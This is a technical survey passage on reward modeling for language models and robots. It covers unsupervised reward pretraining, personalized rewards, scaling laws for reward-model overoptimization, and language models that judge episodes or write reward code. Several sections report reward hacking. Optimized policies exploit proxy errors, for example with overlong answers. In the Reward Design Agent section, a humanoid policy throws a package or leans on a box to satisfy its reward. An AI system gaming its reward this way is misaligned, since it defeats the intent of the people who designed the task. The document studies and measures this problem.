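Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, build comparisons from web pages about mathematics, without votes or chatbot responses. They cut the pages into passages and split each passage into a beginning and a continuation. For each beginning, they train the reward model to score the true continuation above the continuations of the other passages in the same batch. A batch of 32 passages provides 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

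After training on up to 11 million tokens, a Llama model with 3 billion weights gained as much as 7.7 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. It gained up to 16.1 points on mathematics, the subject of the training text, and up to 5.4 on safety. These are the highest gains at any point in training, so someone without benchmark labels might stop training at a worse point. The model's average score was still only 36.2%. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights reached 57.0%, but it started from a version already tuned to follow instructions.

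The wrong continuations have to be hard to reject. When Fan and colleagues split passages only between sentences, the gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. Their method of keeping sentences whole discarded many passages, so those left in a batch tended to come from unrelated pages, and the model could pick the right continuation by topic alone. When they split passages mid-sentence, many passages in a batch came from the same page, so the model had to follow the argument more closely.

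Li and colleagues give a mathematical account of this for their image captions. If the model can represent any score, and training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on independently drawn examples, the best score for a response y to a prompt x is, up to a constant,

score = log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

where p is the probability of the response among the preferred examples and q its probability among the rejected ones. If the rejected examples are responses to other prompts, q doesn't depend on x. The score then measures how strongly the response is associated with the prompt, and two solutions to the same problem can score equally even if one is wrong.

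The formula also explains how a reward model can learn the wrong reward from cheap comparisons. Li and colleagues trained one head to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images. It scored only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing, because human and machine captions differ in length and style as well as accuracy. Askell and colleagues had better results with a similar method on Reddit data. Training on comparisons between human and model text helped their models learn from summary comparisons later. Those later labels could correct the reward, whereas Li and colleagues tested their head without training it on any target labels.

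Fan and colleagues also used their Qwen reward model to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-weight chatbot's accuracy on MATH rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. But it rose to 39.9% with a control reward model that had the same encoder and an untrained, random head, so most of the improvement did not depend on the web comparisons. An 8-billion-weight chatbot went from 42.3% to 43.7% with the trained reward model and to 42.8% with the random one.

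They compared these results with those of reward models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used preference data that people and AI models curated together on a much larger scale. The better of two Skywork models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, raised the chatbots' accuracy to 43.9% and 46.5%. Web text came close to the curated labels for the smaller chatbot, but so did the random head. For the larger chatbot, web text did clearly worse than the curated labels.

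### Shared rewards with personal weights

When several people have different preferences, a reward model can learn what their preferences have in common before it meets a new person. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their method PReF. It gives user i the reward

r_i = λ_i1 φ_1 + λ_i2 φ_2 + … + λ_iJ φ_J

where the φ's are base rewards shared by everyone and the λ's are that user's weights. Training on comparisons from many users finds both. For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the comparisons only have to determine J weights. This is the arrangement that Du and colleagues analyze, with each user as a source task.

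On the PRISM dataset, using more than about six base rewards added little. PReF also asks each user about the pair of responses for which the current weights leave the most uncertainty. Fifteen answers to questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 answers to random questions. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers as PReF to reach the same accuracy.

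PReF fitted weights for each of 28 volunteers using that person's comparisons of 15 pairs of responses. The volunteers then preferred PReF's personalized responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Results from real people with so few labels each are rare.

However, the base rewards for this test came from 84 simulated users. An AI model played each user by adopting a combination of traits, such as a taste for short or formal answers. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated users because PReF needs several users to judge the same pair of responses, and few datasets contain such judgments. The base rewards may not suit a new user who cares about something outside the simulated traits.

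### Whether the labeling cost has only moved

These methods reduce the need for new labels, but some still depend on judgments people made earlier. WorldPM used 15 million preference pairs, which would take a paid judge 125,000 hours to label at 30 seconds per pair. The pairs came from votes that forum users had already cast for their own reasons, and anyone can reuse those votes for any number of tasks. *WildReward* (2026) uses the feedback that people give chatbots in ordinary conversations, and its reward models matched or beat conventional ones without annotated preference pairs. Pretraining on web continuations requires no human judgments.

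The objection applies more strongly to *GRAM*'s 3,000-label result, which relied on 400,000 earlier comparisons, and to PReF, which needs a specially collected dataset before the first new user arrives. Both can still be worthwhile if many tasks or users share the earlier labels.

Free votes also depend on who casts them. Stack Exchange votes reflect what users of mostly technical sites find useful, and Askell and colleagues restricted their Reddit data to communities that they believed had good content. The choice of community made a difference in the WorldPM experiments, where a model trained on Stack Exchange votes agreed with chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for one trained on Reddit votes. Using web text introduces a different bias, because whatever the author wrote next counts as the better continuation, including mistakes.

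Wang and colleagues see the breadth of forum votes as an advantage because it makes a reward model depend less on a few annotators' subjective views. That makes sense for a chatbot that serves the public. But a builder who hires one surgeon to judge robot sutures wants that surgeon's view, and a crowd's preferences could interfere with learning it. When labels were scarce, WorldPM's gains were smallest or nearly smallest on subjective tests, and the experiment with scrambled symbols shows that a conflicting order can increase the number of labels needed. For this builder, unlabeled episodes from the same task may be a safer source for the middle stage than votes from people who judge by other standards.

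## Scaling studies of reward-model size, label count and overoptimization

Someone who pays for labels wants to know how much they will improve the behavior that the reward model selects. Accuracy on held-out comparisons measures this only indirectly. Measuring it directly requires scoring responses selected with different amounts of optimization, using reward models of many sizes trained on different numbers of labels. Collecting that many human judgments would be very expensive.

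### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a large reward model in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true reward. A chatbot wrote two responses to each prompt, and the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these comparisons, then optimized the proxy's score and used the gold model to check whether the true reward rose too.

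"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold reward model with 6 billion weights and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. It generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for validation. It rescaled the gold reward so that the original chatbot's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A response that scores 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the original chatbot's average.

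The design can miss some errors. Real judges sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, while the gold model's labels always match the "true" reward. The gold model and the proxies also started from GPT-3 language models, so if pretraining gave them the same mistaken preference, the gold score would count the mistake as correct. The design is therefore better suited to measuring errors from scarce labels or small models than errors inherited from pretraining.

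Counting labels from a gold model can also understate the effort people would need to produce them. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), a Skywork reward model picks the best of N responses, which is then paired with a random response or the worst one. A linear head on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy from 2,048 pairs with N = 16 as from 8,192 pairs with N = 2. But a person needs at least 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 responses, so labeling the 2,048 pairs would take over 30,000 judgments.

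### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues describe the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon further optimization starts to lower it. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of candidates.

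If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), the best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is 1. This is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. With 22,000 candidates, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75, even though the selected responses have higher proxy scores.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar gain, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

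Random errors in the proxy can explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the predicted one, but not why it eventually falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If the proxy score of a response is one unit higher, its expected true reward is higher by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, this is half a unit. The fraction is always positive, so stronger selection would always help. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution errors. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a policy that optimizes the proxy can produce answers so long that this is no longer true.

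### Size and label count in the same experiments

To isolate the effect of size, Gao and colleagues kept the training set at 90,000 comparisons and the chatbot at 1.2 billion weights. For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β fell as they grew. Larger proxies therefore gave much the same early gains but led to less overoptimization when optimized strongly.

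The effect of label count was less regular. More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Averaged over sizes, the loss after training on 2,000 comparisons was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for giving every response the same score. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the improvement came mostly from the new comparisons rather than the extra training steps.

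Larger proxies did not pass this threshold much earlier than smaller ones, which counts against the idea that a larger pretrained model needs fewer labels. But Gao and colleagues warn that other findings at OpenAI contradicted this result, so it may be specific to their setup. The threshold is not universal, since Galatolo and Beloucif's linear heads were already well above guessing on Nectar with 500 comparisons. Gao and colleagues also found that, above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster as labels were added.

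They also found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss give similar true rewards after selection, regardless of their size and label count. If this holds more widely, developers could use validation loss to compare the value of a larger model with that of more labels, without running the optimization each time.

Spreading labels over time may also help. A builder could train a new proxy on fresh labels in each of k rounds, with each round covering an equal share of the total distance d. If α and β stay the same and the distances add across rounds, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their fitted curve but did not test it.

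### A limit that depends on the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, look for the missing formula for label count. They find that the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the original policy that the builder allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain.

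Their theory starts from a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The judge compares M pairs without knowing which prompt will come next. The policy then sees the prompt and the comparisons and picks a suitable response. Its expected gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is at most

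σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. The first uses only the KL budget. For any positive number t, a standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve, where the gain is close to αd.

The second bound uses only the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so picking one of the others yields only the average reward in expectation. At best, the policy picks the top response among the roughly 2pM that were compared and suit the prompt. The highest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average, so the gain can grow no faster than the square root of log M.

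To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and have the judge compare every pair once, which requires at most M comparisons. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt and stays within the KL budget. If the judge's random mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win. Because the comparisons cover about √(2M) responses instead of 2M, the logarithm is about half as large when M is large, and the gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of about √2.

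If K is large enough not to matter, increasing the number of comparisons M from 1,000 to 100,000 raises log M from 6.9 to 11.5 and the attainable gain by a factor of √(11.5/6.9), or about 1.3. Doubling the gain attainable with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The KL budget should also grow with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the labels' value unused, while a larger one gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's mistakes without raising the limit on the gain.

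### How far labels carry across prompts

The probability p represents how far labels carry over from one prompt to another. A response that the judge compared for one prompt is usually relevant to the next if p is close to 1, but most labels are irrelevant to any given prompt if p is small. The upper bound depends on p and M only through their product pM, so 100,000 comparisons with p = 0.01 give the same bound as 1,000 comparisons with p = 1.

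Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized quantity. They do not derive it from pretraining or measure it for any encoder, so their theory does not predict how many labels a better encoder saves. Better pretraining might raise p. For example, an encoder that represents "the answer contradicts itself" the same way for cooking and chemistry would let a judge's labels on one subject inform scores on the other.

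The theory also assumes that rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Pretrained features are useful because they connect different responses. If the true reward is linear in ten features, a few hundred labels can be enough to score any number of new responses fairly well, and the gain need not stop at a limit set by log M. The formula is therefore not a strict ceiling for reward predictors in general, and experiments are needed to determine whether it describes them.

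### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion weights, as the gold model. The proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, which they fully fine-tuned with a linear head. The gold model and the proxies came from different families, so they may have shared fewer errors than the models in the GPT-3 experiments did.

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and made 300 comparisons for each. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000 prompts). Because they increased M by adding prompts, the experiment does not separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

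To test each proxy, they selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to the results for ten values of M. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

The evidence for diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the square root of log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels contained random mistakes (95.4% compared with 95.1%). The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range, where the square root of log M only goes from 2.5 to 3.6. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better.

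The fitted curves also include a constant, a, which the theoretical formula lacks. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve, but not the prediction that the measured gain rises by a factor of 1.3 between 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons. It also does not test the upper bound. Selecting among 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, so with p = 1 the bound would stop rising at about 1,500 comparisons. The measured gains kept rising but stayed below the bound.

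The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy, and no human judged the responses.

### Larger reward models trained on the same labels

Experiments with human labels don't need a gold model, but they usually measure accuracy instead of the gain from optimization. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset and a benchmark in which people compared five responses to each prompt. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights as reward models. Accuracy rose substantially with model size, and it also rose with the number of training pairs.

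The source of the labels mattered too. A 72-billion-parameter model reached 82.3% accuracy on real users' instructions when trained on about 38,000 human comparisons, but only 74.3% when trained on a much larger set of comparisons labeled by GPT-4o.

The Skywork reward models of Liu and colleagues allow a comparison across two model families, since all of them trained on the same 26 million pairs. The table shows their average scores on seven benchmarks:

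| Weights | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70.9 | – |
| 1 billion | – | 72.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 75.2 | – |
| 3 billion | – | 77.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.8 | – |
| 8 billion | 79.3 | 85.8 |

Larger models scored higher in both families, but at 8 billion weights the two families differed by 6.5 points, more than the gap between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. Better training data could also make up for smaller size. The 1.7-billion-weight model beat the best older reward model with 70 billion weights, which averaged 73.8.

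Larger models also seem less easily misled by style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 54.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 70.1% for the largest, but it barely changed on the easy part. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the same tendency in Qwen2.5 reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Chatbots trained with the smaller reward models lost more of their benchmark score when the benchmark corrected for style.

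Larger models are sometimes only slightly more accurate. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), Qwen2.5 models learned to predict human preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness and summaries. Increasing model size 14-fold, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, raised average accuracy by 3.2 points, from 62.5% to 65.7%.

There is little evidence about the effect of model size when labels are scarce. Galatolo and Beloucif varied model size and the number of labels, and the point at which direct training overtook label propagation did not clearly shift with model size. However, this comparison of two ways of using labels does not measure how many labels each model needs to reach a given accuracy.

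### Capacity or better pretraining

A larger model might do better because its extra weights let it fit more complicated rewards when it trains on the labels, or because it learned more useful features in pretraining. The second explanation matters more to someone with 40 labels because, if it is correct, a small model with equally good features could do just as well.

Comparing released models rarely separates the effect of size from the effect of pretraining. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, full fine-tuning gave 60.5% accuracy with a model of 70 million weights, 66.8% with 1 billion and 68.4% with 3 billion. But the smallest was a Pythia model and the other two were Llama models, so pretraining differed as well as size. Even within one family, a larger model usually predicts text better after pretraining, so it starts reward training with different features as well as more weights.

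Earlier training affects a reward model's score even when architecture and size are fixed. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 models on HelpSteer2, the same small dataset that WorldPM's developers used. A Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 72.9 on RewardBench when training started from the version with only language pretraining, and 84.2 when it started from a version that had also learned from examples of good responses. The score fell to 80.2 when the starting model had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

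Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between pretrained and instruction-tuned starting points. One possible reason is that their dataset was much larger, so the pretrained models could learn from the labels what they lacked. The two experiments also differed in language, model family and benchmark.

Ahrabian and colleagues also tried to predict a reward model's score from its size and four benchmark results. Adding estimates of how familiar each model was with text from five sources, such as GitHub and Wikipedia, cut the average error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This suggests that pretraining data matter in addition to model size, although fitting ten predictors to 40 models risks overfitting.

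The closest thing to a direct test comes from speech recognition. One system proposes several transcripts of a recording, and a second model scores them so that the best can replace the system's first choice, much as in best-of-N selection. In *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) trained scoring models with 5 million to 700 million parameters, starting from both random and pretrained weights.

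Larger pretrained models made fewer errors than smaller ones, but size made no difference among models that started from random weights. Gu and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from knowledge acquired in pretraining, not from a greater capacity to learn from the labeled transcripts. In their fitted formula, making a pretrained model ten times as large has the same effect as using about 5.3 times as much labeled data.

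Converting a reduction in error into an equivalent amount of labeled data can exaggerate the practical benefit. With pretraining, the smallest model needed about 1,000 units of labeled data instead of 30,000 to reach a particular error level. But for models trained from scratch, ten times as much data lowered the error measure by only about 3%, so a 30-fold saving corresponds to an improvement of about 5%. The researchers also expect model size to matter without pretraining once there are enough labels. Their result applies when a shortage of labels limits performance, as it does for most people building reward predictors.

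Studies in other fields suggest that larger models benefit more from pretraining. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compares training from scratch with four kinds of pretraining at twelve model sizes on particle-physics data. Pretraining lowered the loss at every size and lowered it more for larger models. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that larger models of brain activity gained more from additional pretraining data.

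Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied size and pretraining data separately for translation and summarization. They fitted the loss after fine-tuning on D examples with

loss = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

where X is either the model's size or the amount of pretraining text, and A, E, α and β are constants. Under this formula, making X c times as large reduces the number of examples needed for the same loss by a factor of c^(α/β). The exponent α was usually larger for size than for pretraining text, so doubling the model tended to help more than doubling the text. This doesn't show that capacity matters more during fine-tuning, because the larger models had also learned more from the same text.

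Another approach is to express pretraining as a number of labels. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) adds a "pre-learned data size", D_l, to the usual formula:

loss = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

If D_l = 100 and β = 0.5, the first 40 examples reduce the avoidable part of the loss, initially B/D_l, by only 6%, and halving it takes 10,000 examples. The curve starts out flat because pretraining is already worth many examples. However, a flat start does not prove that pretraining has taught the model much about the reward. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models also improved little over their first 2,000 comparisons, and their predictions were close to chance.

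A cleaner test for reward models would train networks of several sizes on the same 40, 400, 4,000 and 40,000 labels, from both random and pretrained weights. It would also compare a small network pretrained for a long time with a larger one whose pretraining stopped once it predicted text equally well. If the larger network still needed fewer labels, its capacity would be helping directly, rather than through better text prediction. If the difference disappeared, a builder could use the smaller network without needing more labels. None of these reward-model studies included both controls.

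## Experiments with language models that score or write rewards

In the experiments so far, the expert's labels changed at least some weights, even if only those of a linear head. A language model can also use labels in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. This changes no weights, so the builder doesn't need to fit a head and doesn't risk distorting the encoder.

### Judging episodes from a prompt

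In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to score an agent's episodes. For each episode, the prompt contained a task description, the user's objective, a text record of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode met the objective. The user could state the objective in words or give a few labeled examples. A small program turned the answer "yes" or "no" into a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent trained on these rewards.

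The first task was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. The agent played the second player and had to learn a user's rule, such as rejecting any offer below 30%. With ten labeled offers, GPT-3 judged about as accurately as a small neural network trained on the same ten. With one labeled offer and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate, while the network, which could not read the explanation, did much worse. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about 32 percentage points.

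The second task used no examples. The prompt gave GPT-3 the payoffs of a two-player game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes that met a well-known objective, such as equality or the greatest total payoff. Its answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the prompt named no objective.

In the third task, an agent bargained over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as stubborn or competitive. The prompt contained three negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. GPT-3 labeled 90% of new negotiations correctly, while a network trained on the same three labels labeled 50% correctly and needed hundreds more labels to match GPT-3's accuracy. Agents trained on GPT-3's rewards used the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

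That saving reflects more than prompting, because GPT-3 was pretrained and had the explanations as well as the labels, while the network started from random weights. A fairer test of prompting would compare it with a head trained on the frozen features of the same language model.

### Writing the reward as code

A language model can also write a program that computes the reward. For the cup task, the program might add reward as the cup gets closer to the shelf and give a bonus when the gripper opens with the cup upright. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, developed a search for such programs that works as follows:

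1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions.
2. It writes 16 reward functions in Python. Each one also reports its components separately, such as the distance to a target and a penalty for spinning.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each function that runs without errors.
4. A fixed test, called the fitness function, measures how well each policy does the task.
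5. GPT-4 receives the best function and a text summary of how its components and its fitness changed during training. It then writes 16 revised functions.

Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one task could require training 400 policies. GPT-4 can learn more from the summary of components than from the final fitness. If a component barely changes during training, it probably gives the policy little guidance, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. Leaving out the component values lowered the average score by 28.6% on the nine tasks tested.

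Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%). The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the human versions, and the tasks covered ten kinds of robot.

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote one reward function from a compact description of the environment, without the large search, then corrected any errors that appeared when the code ran. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on expert-written code, or better. The researchers also taught simulated robots six movements, such as a back flip, that had no expert-written reward. Judging from video, they counted at least 94% of attempts at each movement as successful.

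A person can then improve the code by watching the trained policy and describing what is wrong. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first draft of the code was reasonably good, but helped less when it was poor. A few sentences of feedback can therefore produce an improvement that might otherwise take many labels.

Eureka needs no expert labels, but its fitness function can score any number of simulated attempts, which effectively provides unlimited success labels. The owner of the cup robot has only 40 verdicts and a log of recordings. Ma and colleagues also tested a version in which a person's comments replaced the automatic feedback. With this version, a simulated humanoid learned to run a little more slowly but more stably, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the result.

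### Later reward-code systems

Several newer systems change how the search works. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate functions in a tree and concentrates on promising branches, *MLREF* (2026) reuses pieces of earlier reward functions, and *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short subtasks with simpler rewards. The search can still require training many policies. In its comparisons, *MLREF* allowed RF-Agent 80 updates, as many training runs as one Eureka search.

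Other systems do not need a hand-written fitness function. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) have the language model generate its own performance measures from a description of the system and the goal. They give the model no source code and report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. But the average candidate failed, so a builder has to run the search several times and keep the best result.

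A policy can also satisfy a fitness function in ways nobody wanted. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) reran Eureka with GPT-5 on a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it to a target. The policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead. In their own system, the Reward Design Agent, GPT-5 watches videos of each policy, scores it on every step of the instruction and describes what went wrong.

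In one round, GPT-5 detected that the humanoid was leaning its torso on the box instead of using its hands. It changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands, so leaning alone no longer produced that reward. Over the whole search, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy had moved the box to the target almost from the start, so the success rate could not have revealed the problem.

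Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for human-written rewards, though Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two systems were close, at 0.95 and 0.87. GPT-4.1 assigned these scores from video. The reviewer was also an OpenAI model, so both may have overlooked the same mistakes.

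*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) identifies a related weakness in earlier systems, which show the language model the outcome of training but not which incentive caused a failure. Its method for teams of agents adds direct measurements of which actions the reward favors.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to learning from a few expert labels. Its language model gets no task description. It is given states from expert and random attempts, writes functions meant to score the expert states higher, and revises them using the states they score wrongly. On 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with doors, keys and balls, eight expert attempts per level were enough for these functions to separate held-out expert attempts from random ones perfectly. An older method that trains a neural network for the same purpose used 2,000 expert attempts per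 task and usually produced worse policies. However, expert attempts are fairly easy to tell from random ones, so perfect separation does not guarantee a good reward.

### Reward models trained to read examples

GPT-3 learned to use examples in its prompt only as a by-product of predicting text. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model specifically to use such examples, a method they call in-context reward modeling (ICRM).

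Each training step takes a comparison from a public preference dataset and places between 1 and 16 other labeled comparisons before it. The model reads them and gives each of the two new responses a utility and a confidence value. It turns the two utilities into a preference probability as in the Bradley-Terry model. The confidence values determine how certain the model is of this probability, which it represents as a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. With N examples in the prompt, the loss is

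loss = −average of log z + (λ/N) × KL(Beta distribution, uniform distribution)

where z is a draw from the Beta distribution for the response that people preferred. The first term favors the recorded choice. The second pulls the model back toward having no opinion, and it weakens as the number of examples grows. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 11/12, or 0.92, for one example and at 0.994 for 16. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no such stopping point and keeps falling as the probability approaches 1.

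Training took about 65,000 comparisons. After that the weights stay fixed, and a new expert only has to supply examples. Hong and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion weights on RM-Bench, using examples from the same category as each test comparison. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over four random draws of examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Chat | Safety | Code | Math | Average |
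|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 59.5 | 92.0 | 53.3 | 58.0 | 65.7 |
| 16 | 64.5 | 92.4 | 54.3 | 58.7 | 67.4 |
| 64 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| None (ordinary reward model) | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |

Even with 64 examples per category, ICRM only matched an ordinary reward model that was given none, so it saves no labels for common preferences. It can, however, adapt to an expert who disagrees with the training data. Ordinary reward models did not gain this ability when their prompts included the same examples. The accuracy of the one in the table fell from 70.2% to 67.8% with 64 examples.

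Hong and colleagues also used ICRM as the reward for training a small language model on math problems, with eight pairs of right and wrong solutions in the prompt. The trained model solved 53.8% of 500 test problems, compared with 51.4% for an ordinary reward model and 50.4% for a program that checked the final answers. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these results do not establish which reward was best.

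### Cost, inspection and state information

A prompted model has to run once for every score. For the cup robot, that means 1,000 runs to score whole episodes, or up to 400,000 to score every timestep. Adding examples to the prompt increases the compute each run needs. For ICRM, the examples and the response must also fit within 16,384 tokens.

Reward code needs the language model only when the code is being written or revised. GRACE used about 2,000 model calls per task on simulated walking robots, and scoring a state afterward took almost no computation. This matters most during reinforcement learning, which required each candidate reward to score 50 million steps in Lee and colleagues' tabletop experiments.

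With reward code, the slowest step is often training policies to test it. Each policy in the Text2Reward experiments took between half an hour and ten hours to train. At that rate, Eureka's 400 policies would take between 200 and 4,000 hours, although Eureka used a much faster simulator. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this training by having a model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt, with no reward function. However, it reaches lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

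Code is also easier to inspect and repair. An engineer can see that the reward for moving a box depends on contact with both hands, and change that line. But reading a reward function does not fully reveal how a policy trained on it will behave. Some of Eureka's functions were negatively correlated with the human-written rewards and still trained better policies. A prompted model can output reasons for its scores, but those reasons may not be what produced the scores. ICRM outputs only numbers, so the builder can inspect and edit the examples but not the rule the model derived from them.

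Reward code takes named quantities such as positions, speeds and contact forces as input. A simulator supplies these directly, but a physical robot has to estimate them. Xie and colleagues did so with a depth camera and a model that outlines objects in images. GRACE had trouble with a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Sapora and colleagues expect neural networks to handle raw images better than code.

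A prompted language model that takes only text needs a text record of each episode. Kwon and colleagues wrote a separate program for each task to convert episodes into text. If the program omits a detail, such as a crack in the cup, that detail cannot affect the score. Models that also take images can judge the robot's video directly.

### Whether examples teach or select a criterion

Three yes-or-no labels have only eight possible patterns, so by themselves they can distinguish at most eight criteria. In the negotiation task, GPT-3 must also have relied on the name of the style in the question, the explanations, and what it had learned in pretraining.

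Selecting a criterion the model already has takes few labels. If each label rules out half the candidates, ten are enough to pick one out of about 1,000. The counting argument from the theory of fine-tuning gives a similar result for reward code. With 40 labels to choose among 16 programs, its bound is about √(log 16 / 40), or 0.26. This is still large, but far below the 2.3 for a fine-tuned language model. The bound holds only if the language model writes all 16 programs before seeing the labels.

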